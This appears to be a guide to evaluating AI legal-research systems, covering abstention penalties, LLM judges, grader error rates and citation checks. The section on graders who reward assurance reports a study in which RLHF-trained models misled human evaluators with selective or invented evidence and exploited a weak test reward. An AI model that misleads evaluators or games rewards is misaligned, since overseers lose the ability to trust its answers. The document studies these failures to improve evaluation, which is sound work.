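| Model | Picked a holding when none was right | Abstained when the right holding was there |
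|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 85.6% | 2.1% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 81.1% | 2.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 37.8% | 4.2% |
| Jev 1.14 | 30.1% | 26.2% |
| Qwen3-8B, without extra training | 21.8% | 58.1% |

The last column shows how often each model abstained when it could have answered. Compared with Gemini, Jev picked a holding on about 130 fewer of the items that had no correct holding, but it also abstained needlessly about 800 more times. An evaluator who looked only at the first column would rank Qwen3-8B first, although it abstained on more than half of the questions it could have answered.

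A model can also state high confidence in a wrong pick. In a pilot on 1,000 items, Demir asked GPT-6 Luna how sure it was of each answer. Its average stated confidence was 91 percent when it picked a holding although none was right. Treating every answer below 90 percent confidence as an abstention reduced the wrong picks about as much as letting a decision model veto answers. However, an evaluator needs questions with known answers to find such a threshold.

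A second model can catch some of these errors. On the 3,720 items that Demir set aside for this comparison, Gemini alone cited a wrong holding in 18.4 percent and needlessly sent 3.0 percent to a lawyer for review. When Demir accepted Gemini's answer only if a cheap decision model gave the same one, wrong citations fell to 9.4 percent and needless reviews rose to 12.7 percent. The share of correct answers barely changed. To weigh the two kinds of error, Demir uses

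cost = k × wrong citations + needless reviews

where k is how many needless reviews one wrong citation is worth. Per 100 items, Gemini alone costs 18.4k + 3.0 and the pair costs 9.4k + 12.7, so the pair is better once k is above about 1.1. If k is 5, the costs are 95.0 and 59.7. Demir knows of no measured value of k for legal research, but few lawyers would put it near 1, because a needless review takes a lookup and a wrong citation can end in sanctions.

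The exact percentages would probably change under other conditions. The generative models ran at their lowest reasoning setting and could not search. In practice, authority can also be missing for other reasons, such as a court having overruled the case, and a model may handle those situations better or worse than a swapped holding.

### Telling the system how it will be scored

An evaluator who applies a penalty only after the test can use it to rank two systems, but gives neither a reason to abstain during the test. Kalai and colleagues therefore propose writing the scoring rule into each question. They tried this with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, and the models abstained more as the threshold rose. But with penalties of 3 and 9 and no other safeguard, all four scored below zero, which is worse than a system that answered nothing would have scored.

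Smaller models may not follow such a rule at all. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) tested 12 versions of four open models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters each, on short factual questions. With the threshold at 75 percent, the models abstained on an average of 20 percent of the questions. When Moon added a line telling them to reply only with an answer or with "I abstain", abstention rose to 91 percent. If the models had been applying the threshold, raising it from 50 to 90 percent should have increased abstention further. Instead, abstention fell by 0.8 points, which indicates that the models were responding to the added instruction and not to the threshold.

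Without the extra line, models made some decisions that no consistent policy would produce, such as declining a question at a low threshold and answering it at a higher one. In the worst case, this happened on 40 percent of a model's questions. The company can run the same check on Systems A and B by asking each question twice, once with a penalty of 1 and once with a penalty of 9. If a system declines a question at 1 but answers it at 9, that is evidence that it is not following the rule.

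The company's managers will not type a scoring rule into their questions, so the evaluator should also test both systems without one. Or the company can put the rule in the standing instructions sent with every question, and test the systems with those instructions.

### When graders reward assurance

A grader who does not know which answers are wrong may rely on qualities she can see. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier research in which people approved flawed answers that were assertive, flattering or wordy. Nagl reports that law graders give higher marks for legible handwriting, length and jargon, and that LLM judges also favor long answers.

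Training can make the problem worse. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers collect people's ratings of a model's answers, train a second model to imitate those ratings, and then train the original model to produce answers the second rates highly. If the raters cannot tell correct answers from convincing wrong ones, the model gets the same reward for either.

Wen and colleagues tested people who had to check a language model's work. A small model answered questions about passages several thousand words long, choosing one of two options and arguing for it. Thirty-five evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to decide which option was right. In a second task, ten engineering students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct and could run it on their own test cases.

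After RLHF, evaluators approved more answers, but the answers were hardly more accurate. On questions the model got wrong both before and after training, approval of the wrong answer rose from 41.0 to 65.1 percent when training used task-specific ratings, and from 46.7 to 70.2 percent when it used ratings from a general chatbot site. Approval of wrong programs rose by 18.3 points. The evaluators' comments suggest this happened because the trained model supported wrong options with selective or invented evidence and with arguments that were consistent but untrue.

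The study resembles legal grading in one respect, since three minutes is too short to read the passage, just as a few minutes is too short to find the Texas ruling. The results still call for caution because both models are now old and had only about 7 billion parameters. In the programming task, the researchers also rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests, which encouraged the model to exploit that weakness, although this reward matched the students' judgments almost as well as those judgments matched each other.

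A more recent legal example comes from the Polish exam for appeals-board members. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* compares how the official examining committee and GPT-4o graded three draft judgments, each written by a different model. GPT-4o was given the committee's grading criteria and the correct legal analysis. The pass mark was 50 out of 100.

| | GPT-4.1: committee / judge | Claude 4 Sonnet: committee / judge | Bielik 2.6: committee / judge |
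|---|---|---|---|
| Use of legal provisions, out of 30 | 0 / 28 | 0 / 28 | 0 / 28 |
| Analysis of the facts, out of 30 | 5 / 27 | 8 / 27 | 4 / 25 |
| Everything else, out of 40 | 32 / 33 | 22 / 35 | 4 / 32 |
| Total | 37 / 88 | 30 / 90 | 8 / 85 |

The committee failed all three drafts, but the LLM judge would have passed them all with high marks. The judge's totals exceed the committee's by 188 points, 146 of them for legal provisions and facts. For legal provisions, the judge gave 28 points to Claude's draft, which cited articles that do not exist, and 28 to Bielik's, which mostly repeated the provisions in the exam question. The judge's highest and lowest totals were only five points apart, compared with 29 for the committee.

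The judge gave high marks even though it had the correct analysis. Its comments dealt mainly with the surface of the drafts and missed most of the weaknesses that the committee found. The committee members were also impressed at first and recognized the errors only when they read more closely. The exam used only three scripts and one judge, by now an old model, so finding out how often LLM judges fail in this way would take larger tests. It does show that a grader given a reference answer may not use it.

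Vague criteria also let wrong answers get credit. *When Rubrics Fail* (2026) used pairs of medical answers, one correct and one with invented content. With a generic rubric, the judge model Qwen3-14B scored the answer with invented content at least as high as the correct one in 32 percent of the pairs whose errors were easy to spot and 45 percent of those of medium difficulty.

None of these experiments varies only how confident an answer sounds, so they cannot separate the effect of confidence from the effects of length, fluency or plausible detail. The company can test this with its own graders by taking some answers with known errors and writing two versions of each with the same content and length, one confident ("The minimum is $1,128") and one tentative ("The minimum appears to be $1,128"). Each attorney sees only one version of each answer. If the confident versions pass more often,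 the attorneys are giving credit for tone.

### Why penalties need graders who catch errors

The penalty of 3 put System B 67 points ahead of System A, but only because specialists had found every error. Suppose instead that the graders catch a share d of the errors and mistake the rest for right answers. System A's 30 errors then bring in 30(1 − d) points that it has not earned and cost it 3 × 30d in penalties:

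A: 70 + 30(1 − d) − 90d = 100 − 120d
B: 68 + 7(1 − d) − 21d = 75 − 28d

The two scores are equal when 92d = 25, or when d is about 27 percent. Below that, A wins again.

| Share of errors caught | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | −20 | 47 |
| 50% | 40 | 61 |
| 27% | 68 | 67 |
| 10% | 88 | 72 |
| 0% | 100 | 75 |

If the graders catch no errors, A gets a perfect score, while B loses points only for its 25 honest abstentions.

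A missed error also weakens the reason to abstain. When graders catch a share d of errors, answering pays if the chance of being right is above

1 − 1 / [d(1 + L)]

With a penalty of 3, this threshold is 75 percent if graders catch every error, 50 percent if they catch half, and zero if they catch a quarter. A developer who trained a model on grades from graders who catch only a quarter of errors would reward every guess, despite the penalty in the instructions.

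The evaluator could raise the penalty to make up for missed errors. If the graders catch half of them, a penalty of 7 restores the 75 percent threshold. But graders also mark some right answers wrong, and a system would then lose eight points instead of four each time. A higher penalty doesn't help with an error that no grader catches, such as the $1,128 minimum when all the graders rely on the printed Code.

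Graders may also catch errors more easily in one system's answers than in the other's. Suppose they catch only 30 percent of A's errors but 80 percent of B's, because B's tentative wording makes them check more closely. A then scores 64 and B about 53, even though the graders' catch rate is above the 27 percent mark for both systems. The evaluator therefore needs a separate estimate of d for each system, or planted errors written in each system's style.

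A small batch of planted errors may not show whether the graders catch more or less than 27 percent of errors. If the attorneys catch 8 of 20, the estimate is 40 percent, but the 95 percent interval runs from about 22 to 61 percent. If they catch 24 of 60, the interval runs from about 29 to 53 percent, which just excludes the rates below 27 percent, where A wins. The planted errors also have to resemble the real ones, because attorneys who catch every misquoted statute may still miss every superseded rule.

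Checking answers for false claims can change a ranking, as a finance evaluation shows. In *AgenticFinBench* (2026), DeepSeek V4.1 Flash ranked first on rubric points alone, but the rubric gave credit for completing tasks with incorrect facts. After an audit for false claims, DeepSeek lost 7.58 points and fell to fourth, while GPT-5.6 Sol lost only 0.27 points and rose from fifth to first. Close ranks may reflect chance, but a system's score typically varied by only about 0.26 points between repeated evaluation runs.

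Training studies support rewarding models for abstaining where errors are easy to catch. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) tested rewards for saying "I don't know" on questions whose answers could be checked automatically, including mathematics problems. Moderate rewards significantly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models. To get the same result in law, a developer must first find graders who can tell whether an answer is correct.

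### Credit for empty hedging

With a penalty of 3, a system that replied "The law is unclear, please consult an attorney" to all 100 questions would score zero and beat System A. Scoring A below zero is reasonable, since advice that is wrong 30 percent of the time may be worse than none. But the company would learn nothing from a system that never answers either.

Some scales make a system that never answers look good. Instead of deducting points for errors, an evaluator can give 1 point for a right answer, 0 for an error and 0.75 for an abstention. Kalai and colleagues show that this creates the same incentives as a 3-point penalty for each error, and it ranks the systems in the same order. A scores 70 and B scores 86.75, but the system that never answers gets 75 out of 100, which a reader could easily take for a respectable result. Published scores are clearer on the penalty scale, where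 abstaining on everything earns zero.

Hedging can also earn an answer credit it doesn't deserve. A system might write that the minimum salary is $1,128 "although the rules may have changed", and a lenient grader might excuse the error because of the caveat. The employer would still have the wrong figure and no idea what had changed. A caveat should excuse a wrong conclusion only if it says which part is doubtful and why. "The minimum is $684 or $1,128, depending on the status of the 2024 rule" is not a right answer to a settled or obscure question, because the system was supposed to find out the rule's status. It can count as an abstention.

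Graders should treat "The law is unclear" differently from "I could not confirm whether the 2024 rule is in force," so that a system gains nothing by presenting a failed search as a gap in the law. The first is a claim about the law and can be false, while the second describes the system's research and could be accurate for the overtime question.

| Reply | Points |
|---|---|
| A right conclusion with support, or a correct and reasoned account of why the law is open | 1 |
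| An admission that the system could not find or confirm the authority | 0 |
| A general warning or a referral to a lawyer, with no reasons | 0 |
| A wrong conclusion, with or without a general caveat | −3 |
| A false claim that the law is unclear or that no authority exists | −3 |

These rules separate systems that would score the same if every abstention earned zero. Suppose 12 of System B's 25 abstentions concern contested or undecided questions and correctly explain why the law is open. The other 13 concern settled or obscure questions, and in each B says it could not confirm the authority. B's score rises from 47 to 59. System C gives the same 68 right and 7 wrong answers but replies "The law on this is unclear" to the other 25 questions. It earns nothing on the 12 open questions, because it gives no reasons, and loses 39 points on the other 13, so it scores 8.

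### What a reasoned abstention should contain

To earn the full point for abstaining on an open question, a system should let the user continue the research from where it stopped. It should identify the exact issue that is unsettled, cite the closest authority, and explain why that authority does not settle it. It should also give the date of its search, the sources it searched, and what the user can safely do in the meantime.

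A good abstention has to do more than recognize that a question is ambiguous. For the shift-notice statute, it would quote the word "prompt", report that a search up to 2 March 2026 found no ruling or agency guidance, and describe how courts have read similar wording in other statutes. It would also note that longer notice is less risky, and that a ruling or a reply from the state labor department could change the answer. For the text message to the customer in Los Angeles, it would have to name the conflicting courts and identify which ruling matters there.

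A system can fake these details too. If it keeps a log of its searches, the evaluator should compare the reply with the log, and she should check the cited authorities as she would for any other answer. Graders who do not know the law will find a false "No court has ruled on this" as hard to spot as a false salary figure. The batch of planted errors should therefore include some false claims that the law is unsettled, such as a well-written reply saying that nothing yet determines the overtime minimum.

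A single score still doesn't show how a system reached it, so Demir recommends publishing two error rates next to accuracy. One is how often the system cites an authority when none fits, and the other is how often it declines to answer when the right authority exists. Moon would also report whether the system's decisions change with the stated threshold. In the example, B needlessly abstained on 13 of the 72 settled and obscure questions, or 18 percent. If a lawyer takes an hour to look up each one, the company pays for 13 hours of research with B and gets 23 fewer wrong answers than with A.

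## Testing a language model used as the grader

Drozdov and colleagues ran thirteen models on 413 questions with about nine criteria each. This required roughly 50,000 yes-or-no grades, far too many for attorneys, so they used an LLM judge. The retail company has only 200 answers, but it will want to grade again whenever a vendor updates its system. Before it relies on an LLM judge, it needs to test how often the judge is wrong, whether it is too lenient or too strict, and whether it makes more mistakes about one system than the other. This test is necessary even with a good rubric, since the judge in the Polish exam study had the correct legal analysis and still passed drafts that the committee had failed.

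### Setting up the test

The company already has most of the material for this test. All three attorneys graded both systems' answers to 40 randomly chosen questions without seeing each other's grades. They also have to grade each rubric criterion separately, without first seeing the judge's grades.

The evaluator uses 15 of the 40 questions to write and adjust the judge's instructions, and keeps the other 25, with 50 answers, for the final test. Both answers to a question have to stay in the same group. If she improved the instructions by studying System A's overtime answer, she could no longer use System B's answer to the same question to test how the judge handles new material. Nagl recommends splitting by task for this reason.

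On the 25 test questions, she compares the judge with the attorneys and the attorneys with each other. She cannot use a human baseline from another study, because agreement depends on how hard the items are. She counts false passes, where the judge passes a criterion that the attorneys fail, separately from false fails, where the judge fails a criterion that the attorneys pass. Two judges with the same overall agreement can differ greatly in how many false passes they give.

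The evaluator should then run the judge at least three times on the same answers. If System A leads System B by three points and each score moves by four points between runs, one run cannot establish which system is ahead. Chen and colleagues set their judge's temperature, which controls randomness, to zero. This makes the grades more repeatable, but the judge may make the same mistakes each time.

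A second judge from another developer can reveal errors specific to the first. The company can also send an attorney every criterion on which the two disagree. This may save less time than the company hopes. Nagl cites a calculus exam in which people still had to grade about 70 percent of the items for the grading to match human accuracy.

The company has to repeat the test when the judge changes. In an audit of essay scoring that Nagl cites, model updates changed judges' strictness by up to 133 points out of 1,000. If the company graded System A with the old judge and System B with the new one, a shift of that size could determine which system scored higher. The company should keep the test answers and the attorneys' grades, run the new judge on those answers, and then regrade both systems. Nagl and colleagues did something similar for *BenGER* when they replaced GPT-5-mini with GPT-5.4-mini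 as the main judge and rescored every answer.

### A fair human baseline

Many studies report that the judge agrees with the experts' majority label more closely than the experts agree with each other. This comparison favors the judge, because a majority label contains fewer individual mistakes than one person's grades.

Suppose three attorneys and a language model each grade 80 percent of answers correctly, independently of each other. The model is as accurate as each attorney, but its agreement rate depends on which grades its own are compared with.

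| Comparison | Agreement |
|---|---|
| One attorney with another | 68% |
| The judge with one attorney | 68% |
| The judge with the attorneys' majority | 74% |
| One attorney with a majority that includes her own grade | 84% |

Only the first two rows are comparable. Comparing 74 percent with 68 percent makes the judge look better than an attorney, while comparing it with 84 percent makes the judge look worse, because each attorney helped produce the majority label she is scored against.

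A judge's rate of agreement with the majority label also means little without the same figure for individual human graders. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) point out in *AltRA-Test* that individual people disagree with the majority label too, so even a good human grader would not score 100 percent.

For *PRBench*, Akyürek and colleagues scored each judge against two experts separately, which allows a fair comparison with the agreement between the experts. Cohen's kappa averaged 0.603 for o4-mini, 0.605 for GPT-4.1 and 0.535 for Claude Haiku 4.5, compared with 0.589 between the experts. o4-mini and GPT-4.1 therefore agreed with the experts about as well as the experts agreed with each other.

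### The judge in Legal Research Bench

To choose a judge for *Legal Research Bench*, Drozdov and colleagues had three attorneys and three models grade 341 rubric items from 45 responses to 15 questions. GPT-5.4 matched the attorneys' majority on 87.4 percent of the items (298), with a kappa of 0.715. It gave false passes on 5.6 percent (19) and false fails on 7.0 percent (24).

| | Majority passes | Majority fails | Total |
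|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 passes | 207 | 19 | 226 |
| GPT-5.4 fails | 24 | 91 | 115 |
| Total | 231 | 110 | 341 |

The 5.6 percent is a share of all 341 items. GPT-5.4 passed 19 of the 110 items that the attorneys failed, or 17 percent, which is the more useful figure for someone worried about bad answers passing.

Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the same overall agreement as GPT-5.4 and a slightly higher kappa, at 0.726, but it was stricter. Its percentages imply 10 false passes and 33 false fails. Drozdov and colleagues chose GPT-5.4 because its errors were more balanced and its pass rate, 66.3 percent, was closest to the majority's 67.7 percent. That choice suits a public ranking, but Gemini would be better for a company that considers a false pass three times as bad as a false fail. With that weighting, Gemini's weighted errors total 63 (3 × 10 + 33) and GPT-5.4's total 81 (3 × 19 + 24).

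The human baseline is harder to interpret because the paper defines it in two ways. The text gives 83.4 percent, with a kappa of 0.644, as the attorneys' agreement with the majority label, but the note to the results table describes the same figures as agreement between pairs of attorneys. The note is probably right, because the table leaves the attorneys' false passes and false fails blank, explaining that they are undefined when two attorneys are compared. Nagl's survey also treats the kappa as agreement between attorneys.

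If so, the attorneys were unanimous on about 75 percent of the items and split two to one on the rest. The average attorney then matched the majority about 92 percent of the time (0.75 + 0.25 × 2/3). GPT-5.4's 87.4 percent is above the 83.4 percent for pairs of attorneys and below the 92 percent, but neither comparison is fair.

The fair figure to compare with the attorneys' 83.4 percent agreement with each other is GPT-5.4's average agreement with each attorney, which the published numbers put between 79 and 87.5 percent. It would be 87.5 percent if GPT-5.4 never contradicted a unanimous panel, and 79 percent if it always sided with the majority on split items, because every time it disagreed with the majority it would then be disagreeing with all three attorneys. It exceeds 83.4 percent only if GPT-5.4 sided with the majority on fewer than about three-quarters of the split items. The study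 therefore supports the claim that GPT-5.4 grades roughly like another attorney, but not that it agrees with attorneys better than they agree with each other.

Drozdov and colleagues also checked whether easy questions had inflated the result. Removing four questions where nearly all grades were the same reduced kappa only to 0.705. They found no sign that judges favored models from their own developer, because each judge agreed least with the attorneys on those models. But a judge that wrongly passed its own developer's answers would also agree less with the attorneys, so a convincing check has to report false passes separately for each developer.

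### The alternative annotator test

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a yes-or-no test of whether a language model can replace a human grader. The test needs at least three people who have all graded the same set of items, usually 50 to 100 items.

The evaluator leaves out one of the three attorneys and checks, for each answer, whether the judge model or that attorney agrees more with the other two. Suppose they tie on 70 of 100 answers, the attorney agrees more on 18, and the judge model agrees more on 12. Counting ties for both, the judge model is at least as good on 82 answers and the attorney on 88.

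The test then gives the judge an allowance, written ε, because human grades cost more. Calderon and colleagues use 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled graders and 0.1 for crowd workers. The judge beats the attorney if

ρ(judge) > ρ(attorney) − ε

by a statistically significant margin, where each ρ is the share of answers on which that grader was at least as good. With an allowance of 0.2, the judge's 82 percent only has to beat 68 percent, and it does so clearly. With an allowance of 0.1 it has to beat 78 percent, and the difference is too small to be significant.

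The evaluator repeats this test for each attorney, correcting for multiple tests. The judge passes if it beats at least half of the attorneys, which here means two out of three. In the example, the judge beat the attorney even though the attorney graded better, so a pass means that the judge is good enough given its cost. An evaluator with more at stake should reduce the allowance or require the judge to beat a larger share of the attorneys.

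Calderon and colleagues tried six language models on ten data sets, none of them legal. On two of the sets, no model passed with plain instructions. Results also varied within a task. On images of skin lesions, all the models they tried passed on color features but struggled with shape features. The company should likewise look at results for criteria about figures and dates, which are easy to check, separately from results for criteria about the quality of an argument.

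The test does not suit contested questions well. When the attorneys disagree, it is hard to establish whether the judge or an attorney agrees better with the rest, and the judge will usually fail. Calderon and colleagues also prove that the ideal judge under their pass-or-fail measure always gives the majority's grade, so the test would favor judges that prefer majority readings, as most did on the Thai bar exam. They propose a variant that takes minority opinions into account.

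Everyone has to grade the same items, which is difficult if the company wants employment lawyers for wage questions and other specialists for product labels. Omar and colleagues designed *AltRA-Test* for such cases. Each answer still needs at least three human grades, but they can come from different people. The test repeatedly samples answers, replaces one human grade per answer with the judge's, and compares agreement in the mixed panel with agreement in the human panel. By default, disagreement may rise by at most 10%. If the attorneys' alpha is 0.60, their disagreement is 0.40, so the mixed panel's disagreement may rise to 0.44, which is an alpha of 0.56.

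Omar and colleagues tested 18 models as judges on 20 data sets. With the standard instructions, 71 of 201 combinations of judge and data set passed, or 35 percent. With the best instructions for each judge, 95 passed. Results depended most on the task, so a judge's pass on someone else's data is weak evidence that it can grade regulatory answers. Omar and colleagues recommend testing a judge on about 100 items, twice as many as the company has set aside.

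### BenGER's judge and answers written by AI

Nagl and colleagues applied Calderon's test to the 45 German case solutions that their reviewers had graded blind. The judge, GPT-5.4-mini, used the same criteria and reference solutions as the reviewers. Its scores had a correlation of 0.76 with the reviewers' average, and kappa for pass or fail was 0.60.

On average, the judge was about as strict as the reviewers, with a mean difference of 0.01 points out of 100, because large errors in both directions cancelled out. On a typical solution, the judge was off by 10.8 points, or 2.7 grade points on the 18-point scale, although the reviewers also differed widely from each other.

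On solutions that people wrote, some with AI help, GPT-5.4-mini beat three of the five reviewers and passed the test. So did Claude Opus 4.7, while four other judges failed. Each reviewer had scored only 7 to 21 of the solutions. The 95 percent interval for the share of reviewers that GPT-5.4-mini beats runs from 0.15 to 0.95, so its pass is only a promising sign.

The results were worse on AI-written solutions, where the correlation with the reviewers was 0.64. When Nagl and colleagues used only the task author's grade as the standard, GPT-5.4-mini matched or beat 60 percent of the reviewers on human-written solutions and none on AI-written ones. All six judges did worse on AI-written solutions. Only 15 of the 45 solutions came from AI systems, but these are the kind of answers the retail company has to grade. A judge tested on student exams should be tested again on AI-written answers.

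### Questions the judge cannot answer

The judges discussed so far had a rubric or a reference answer. *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2026) examines judges that have neither. Its data include business and finance questions, such as how the cost, equity and consolidation methods of reporting ownership differ. According to Nagl's summary of the finding, judges without a reference agree with experts only on questions the judges can answer themselves. He also cites research in which a model's accuracy as a judge tracked its accuracy at solving the same kind of problem.

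For example, a judge that would itself answer $1,128 to the overtime question will probably pass that wrong answer and fail the correct one, $684. If the judge and System A come from the same model, or learned from the same outdated pages, the judge will miss the errors System A makes.

An overall agreement rate can hide a judge's poor grading on questions it cannot answer itself. Suppose a judge without reference answers can answer 70 of the company's 100 questions correctly. It agrees with specialists on 92 percent of answers to those questions, but on only 45 percent of answers to the other 30, slightly worse than a coin toss. Its overall agreement of 78 percent would still look usable.

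The evaluator can test whether the judge's grading depends on knowing the answer by having it answer each test question before it sees any response or reference. She then reports its grading accuracy separately for the questions it got right and those it got wrong. If the two figures differ a lot, the judge needs a reference answer for every question it is likely to get wrong. A specialist should write or check these references, because one written by another language model may contain the same mistake.

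The language model that graded LEXam, the Swiss exam benchmark, had reference answers, and Nagl reports that it passed Calderon's test against three experts. Those experts agreed with each other only moderately, so passing does not establish that the model's grades were usually right.

### Judges that agree with each other

Adding judges helps only if they make different mistakes. GPT-5.4 contradicted the attorneys' majority on 43 of the 341 items in *Legal Research Bench*. If a second judge were equally accurate and its errors were independent, both would be wrong on about five items. If the second judge were wrong on the same 43 items, the two would agree on every item despite those errors.

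Several studies from 2026 suggest that model judges often make the same errors. Rao and Callison-Burch's "Cheaper, Faster, and Wrong in the Same Places" compared language models with the decision model Jev as rubric judges and found that they were wrong in the same places. In "Agreement Without Alignment", Han and Kim had the wording of rubrics clarified without using any human grades, and the judges then agreed more with each other but no more with people. Nagl cites both papers as evidence that agreement between judges does not establish validity.

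Rewriting a vague criterion can make judges agree on wrong grades. If "Gives the correct minimum salary" becomes "Gives $1,128" and that figure is wrong, agreement will rise to nearly 100 percent because every judge checks for the same number. But the judges will pass answers that give $1,128 and fail answers that give the correct salary.

*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) collected 541,000 judgments from 21 models on three general benchmarks. For every model, raw agreement was 33 to 41 percentage points higher than agreement corrected for chance. Some judges gave very stable grades on repeated runs but had a severe position bias, meaning that the order of two answers affected which one they preferred. Stable grades don't rule out this bias, because a judge that always picks the first answer gives the same result whenever the order is the same. When comparing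 answers in pairs, the company should therefore run each pair in both orders and count a win only if the same answer wins both times.

In the same study, none of the 21 judges showed more than a negligible preference for longer answers, unlike the judges in research from 2023. But a model's rank as a judge could change by as many as 14 places from one benchmark to another, so a good result on general questions does not show that a model can judge answers to legal ones.

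Rankings of systems can also look more certain than they are. In *LexRubric*, Chen and colleagues compared their judge, Qwen3.6-27B, with three other judges and three legal experts. On a scale where 1 means an identical order, its ranking scored 0.97 to 0.99 against the other judges' rankings and 0.80 against the experts'. Part of this difference arises because the judges ranked 18 models whose scores ran from 6 to 75 percent, which are easy to put in order, while the experts ranked only six. On individual criteria, the judge agreed with each expert 79 percent of the time, with a kappa of 0.589. Without a figure for the experts' agreement with each other, a reader cannot tell whether that is good.

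### Correcting a score for the judge's errors

If the judge's error rates are known, the evaluator can estimate what score the attorneys would have given. She needs the judge's sensitivity, the share of criteria the attorneys pass that the judge also passes, and its specificity, the share they fail that the judge also fails. For GPT-5.4 in *Legal Research Bench*, sensitivity is 207/231, or 0.896, and specificity is 91/110, or 0.827. The corrected pass rate is

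(observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If the judge passes 80 percent of a system's criteria, the estimated true pass rate is (0.80 + 0.827 − 1) / (0.896 + 0.827 − 1), or about 87 percent. The estimate is higher than the observed rate because a system this good meets most criteria, which leaves many more chances for false fails than for false passes. At an observed rate of 40 percent, the estimate is lower, about 31 percent.

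The corrected figure is less precise than it looks. With 231 passed items, the 95 percent interval for sensitivity runs from about 0.85 to 0.93, and the corrected figure falls from 93 to 83 percent as sensitivity rises across that range. The true uncertainty is greater because the 341 items came from only 15 questions.

The correction also moves the score towards the attorneys' majority label rather than the ground truth, so it reproduces any mistake most of them make. Because the formula corrects an average, it does not identify which criteria the judge graded wrongly, so the company cannot learn from it whether a particular answer is safe to use.

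The judge's error rates may differ between systems, which is a more serious problem for a comparison. Suppose the 50 test answers have nine criteria each, giving 225 criteria per system. The attorneys pass 170 and fail 55 for both systems, so the systems are equally good. But System A's answers sound more confident, and this makes the judge more likely to pass criteria that the attorneys failed.

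| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria the attorneys pass | 170 | 170 |
| False fails by the judge | 15 | 20 |
| Criteria the attorneys fail | 55 | 55 |
| False passes by the judge | 17 | 7 |
| Pass rate according to the judge | 76% | 70% |
| Corrected with the average error rates | 80% | 71% |
| Corrected with each system's own rates | 76% | 76% |

Using average error rates increases System A's false lead from about seven points to ten. The evaluator has to estimate the rates separately for each system, and again if a vendor changes its system's writing style. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) includes both error rates in the estimate of a system's score, and has an extension for judges whose accuracy varies across kinds of output. The same approach could treat settled and obscure questions separately, since a judge is likely to make different errors on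 each.

### How small errors add up under all-pass scoring

A judge that is right about most criteria can still be wrong about many whole answers. Suppose a judge passes a criterion with probability 0.896 when the answer meets it and 0.173 when the answer misses it, and that its errors are independent. It would give a full pass to an answer that meets all nine of its criteria only 37 percent of the time (0.896⁹). It would also give a full pass to an answer that misses one of the nine about 7 percent of the time (0.896⁸ × 0.173).

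In practice, GPT-5.4 did better than it would have if its errors on individual items were independent. Its verdict on whether a response passed every item matched the attorneys' majority on 39 of 45 responses (86.7 percent), with a kappa of 0.710. These two figures suggest that the attorneys gave a full pass to about 16 of the 45. The responses averaged 7.6 items each, so independent errors would have led GPT-5.4 to fail about nine of those 16, but it disagreed with the attorneys on only six of all 45 responses.

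The judge's errors must therefore have clustered in certain responses. Many probably fell on responses that failed another criterion anyway, where a false fail does not change the result. This is good for the ranking, but it means an evaluator cannot calculate the error rate for whole answers from the error rate for criteria and has to measure it directly.

The 86.7 percent agreement figure also does not show whether the judge failed correct responses or passed faulty ones. If all six disagreements were false fails, the judge rejected 6 of about 16 fully correct responses, or 38 percent. If all six were false passes, it accepted 6 of about 29 faulty ones, or 21 percent. With only 45 responses, the 95 percent interval for the agreement runs from about 74 to 94 percent. Drozdov and colleagues consider their all-pass scores slightly conservative because the judge gave more false fails than false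 passes on individual criteria. That is plausible, but counts of both errors for whole responses would be better evidence.

### What to publish beside the score

A reader who sees only "System A: 76 percent" cannot tell whether the score reflects the system's performance or the judge's. The evaluator should publish the following with the score.

| Entry | What to report |
|---|---|
| Judge | The model and exact version, its settings, the full instructions and the date |
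| Test sample | The number of questions, answers and attorneys, how she chose them, and confirmation that none of the questions helped to write the instructions |
| Errors on criteria | The four counts for each system, as in the table for GPT-5.4 |
| Errors on whole answers | How many fully correct answers the judge failed, and how many faulty ones it passed |
| Human baseline | The judge's agreement with each attorney, and the attorneys' agreement with each other, on the same items |
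| Type of question | The same results for settled and obscure questions, and for questions the judge could and could not answer itself |
| Repeated runs | The lowest and highest score for each system |
| Second judge | Its scores, and how often both judges contradict the attorneys on the same criterion |
| Score | The judge's figure and the corrected one, with an interval that treats all criteria from one question as a group |

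For the retail company, the judge's error rate on each system matters most. The judge passed 17 of the 55 criteria that System A failed, or 31 percent, and 7 of the 55 that System B failed, or 13 percent. With so few failed criteria, the 95 percent intervals are wide, about 20 to 44 percent for A and 6 to 24 percent for B. If the company cannot afford enough attorney grades to narrow these intervals, it should report that the two systems are too close to tell apart and have its attorneys grade the answers that will decide the purchase.

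## Checks that need no answer key

Comparing graders with each other cannot reveal an error they all make, but some faults can be found without a reference answer. An evaluator who doesn't know the minimum salary can still discover that a cited case does not exist, or that a system answers $684 at one time and $1,128 at another. Failing such a check is usually good evidence against an answer, but passing is weaker evidence for it.

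### Does the source exist, still apply and support the claim?

The evaluator lists each claim in an answer with the authority cited for it, then asks three questions about each authority.

| Question | Steps | What a failure proves | What a pass leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it exist? | Look up the citation and open the document | The citation is wrong, unless the database is incomplete | Whether the authority is in force or relevant |
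| Is it still good law? | Search for later rulings, amendments and orders that set it aside | The claim relies on law that no longer applies | Whether it governs this user and supports the claim |
| Does it support the claim? | Read the passage and enough around it to see who is speaking | The answer misuses its source, though its conclusion may be right | Whether other authority contradicts it |

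Software can do most of the checking only for the first question. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, describes free tools from the Free Law Project, a nonprofit, that compare citations with a collection of more than 18 million. For the second question, lawyers use a citator, a service that records how later courts treated a case. The established citators require a subscription. Hicks leaves the third question to a careful reader.

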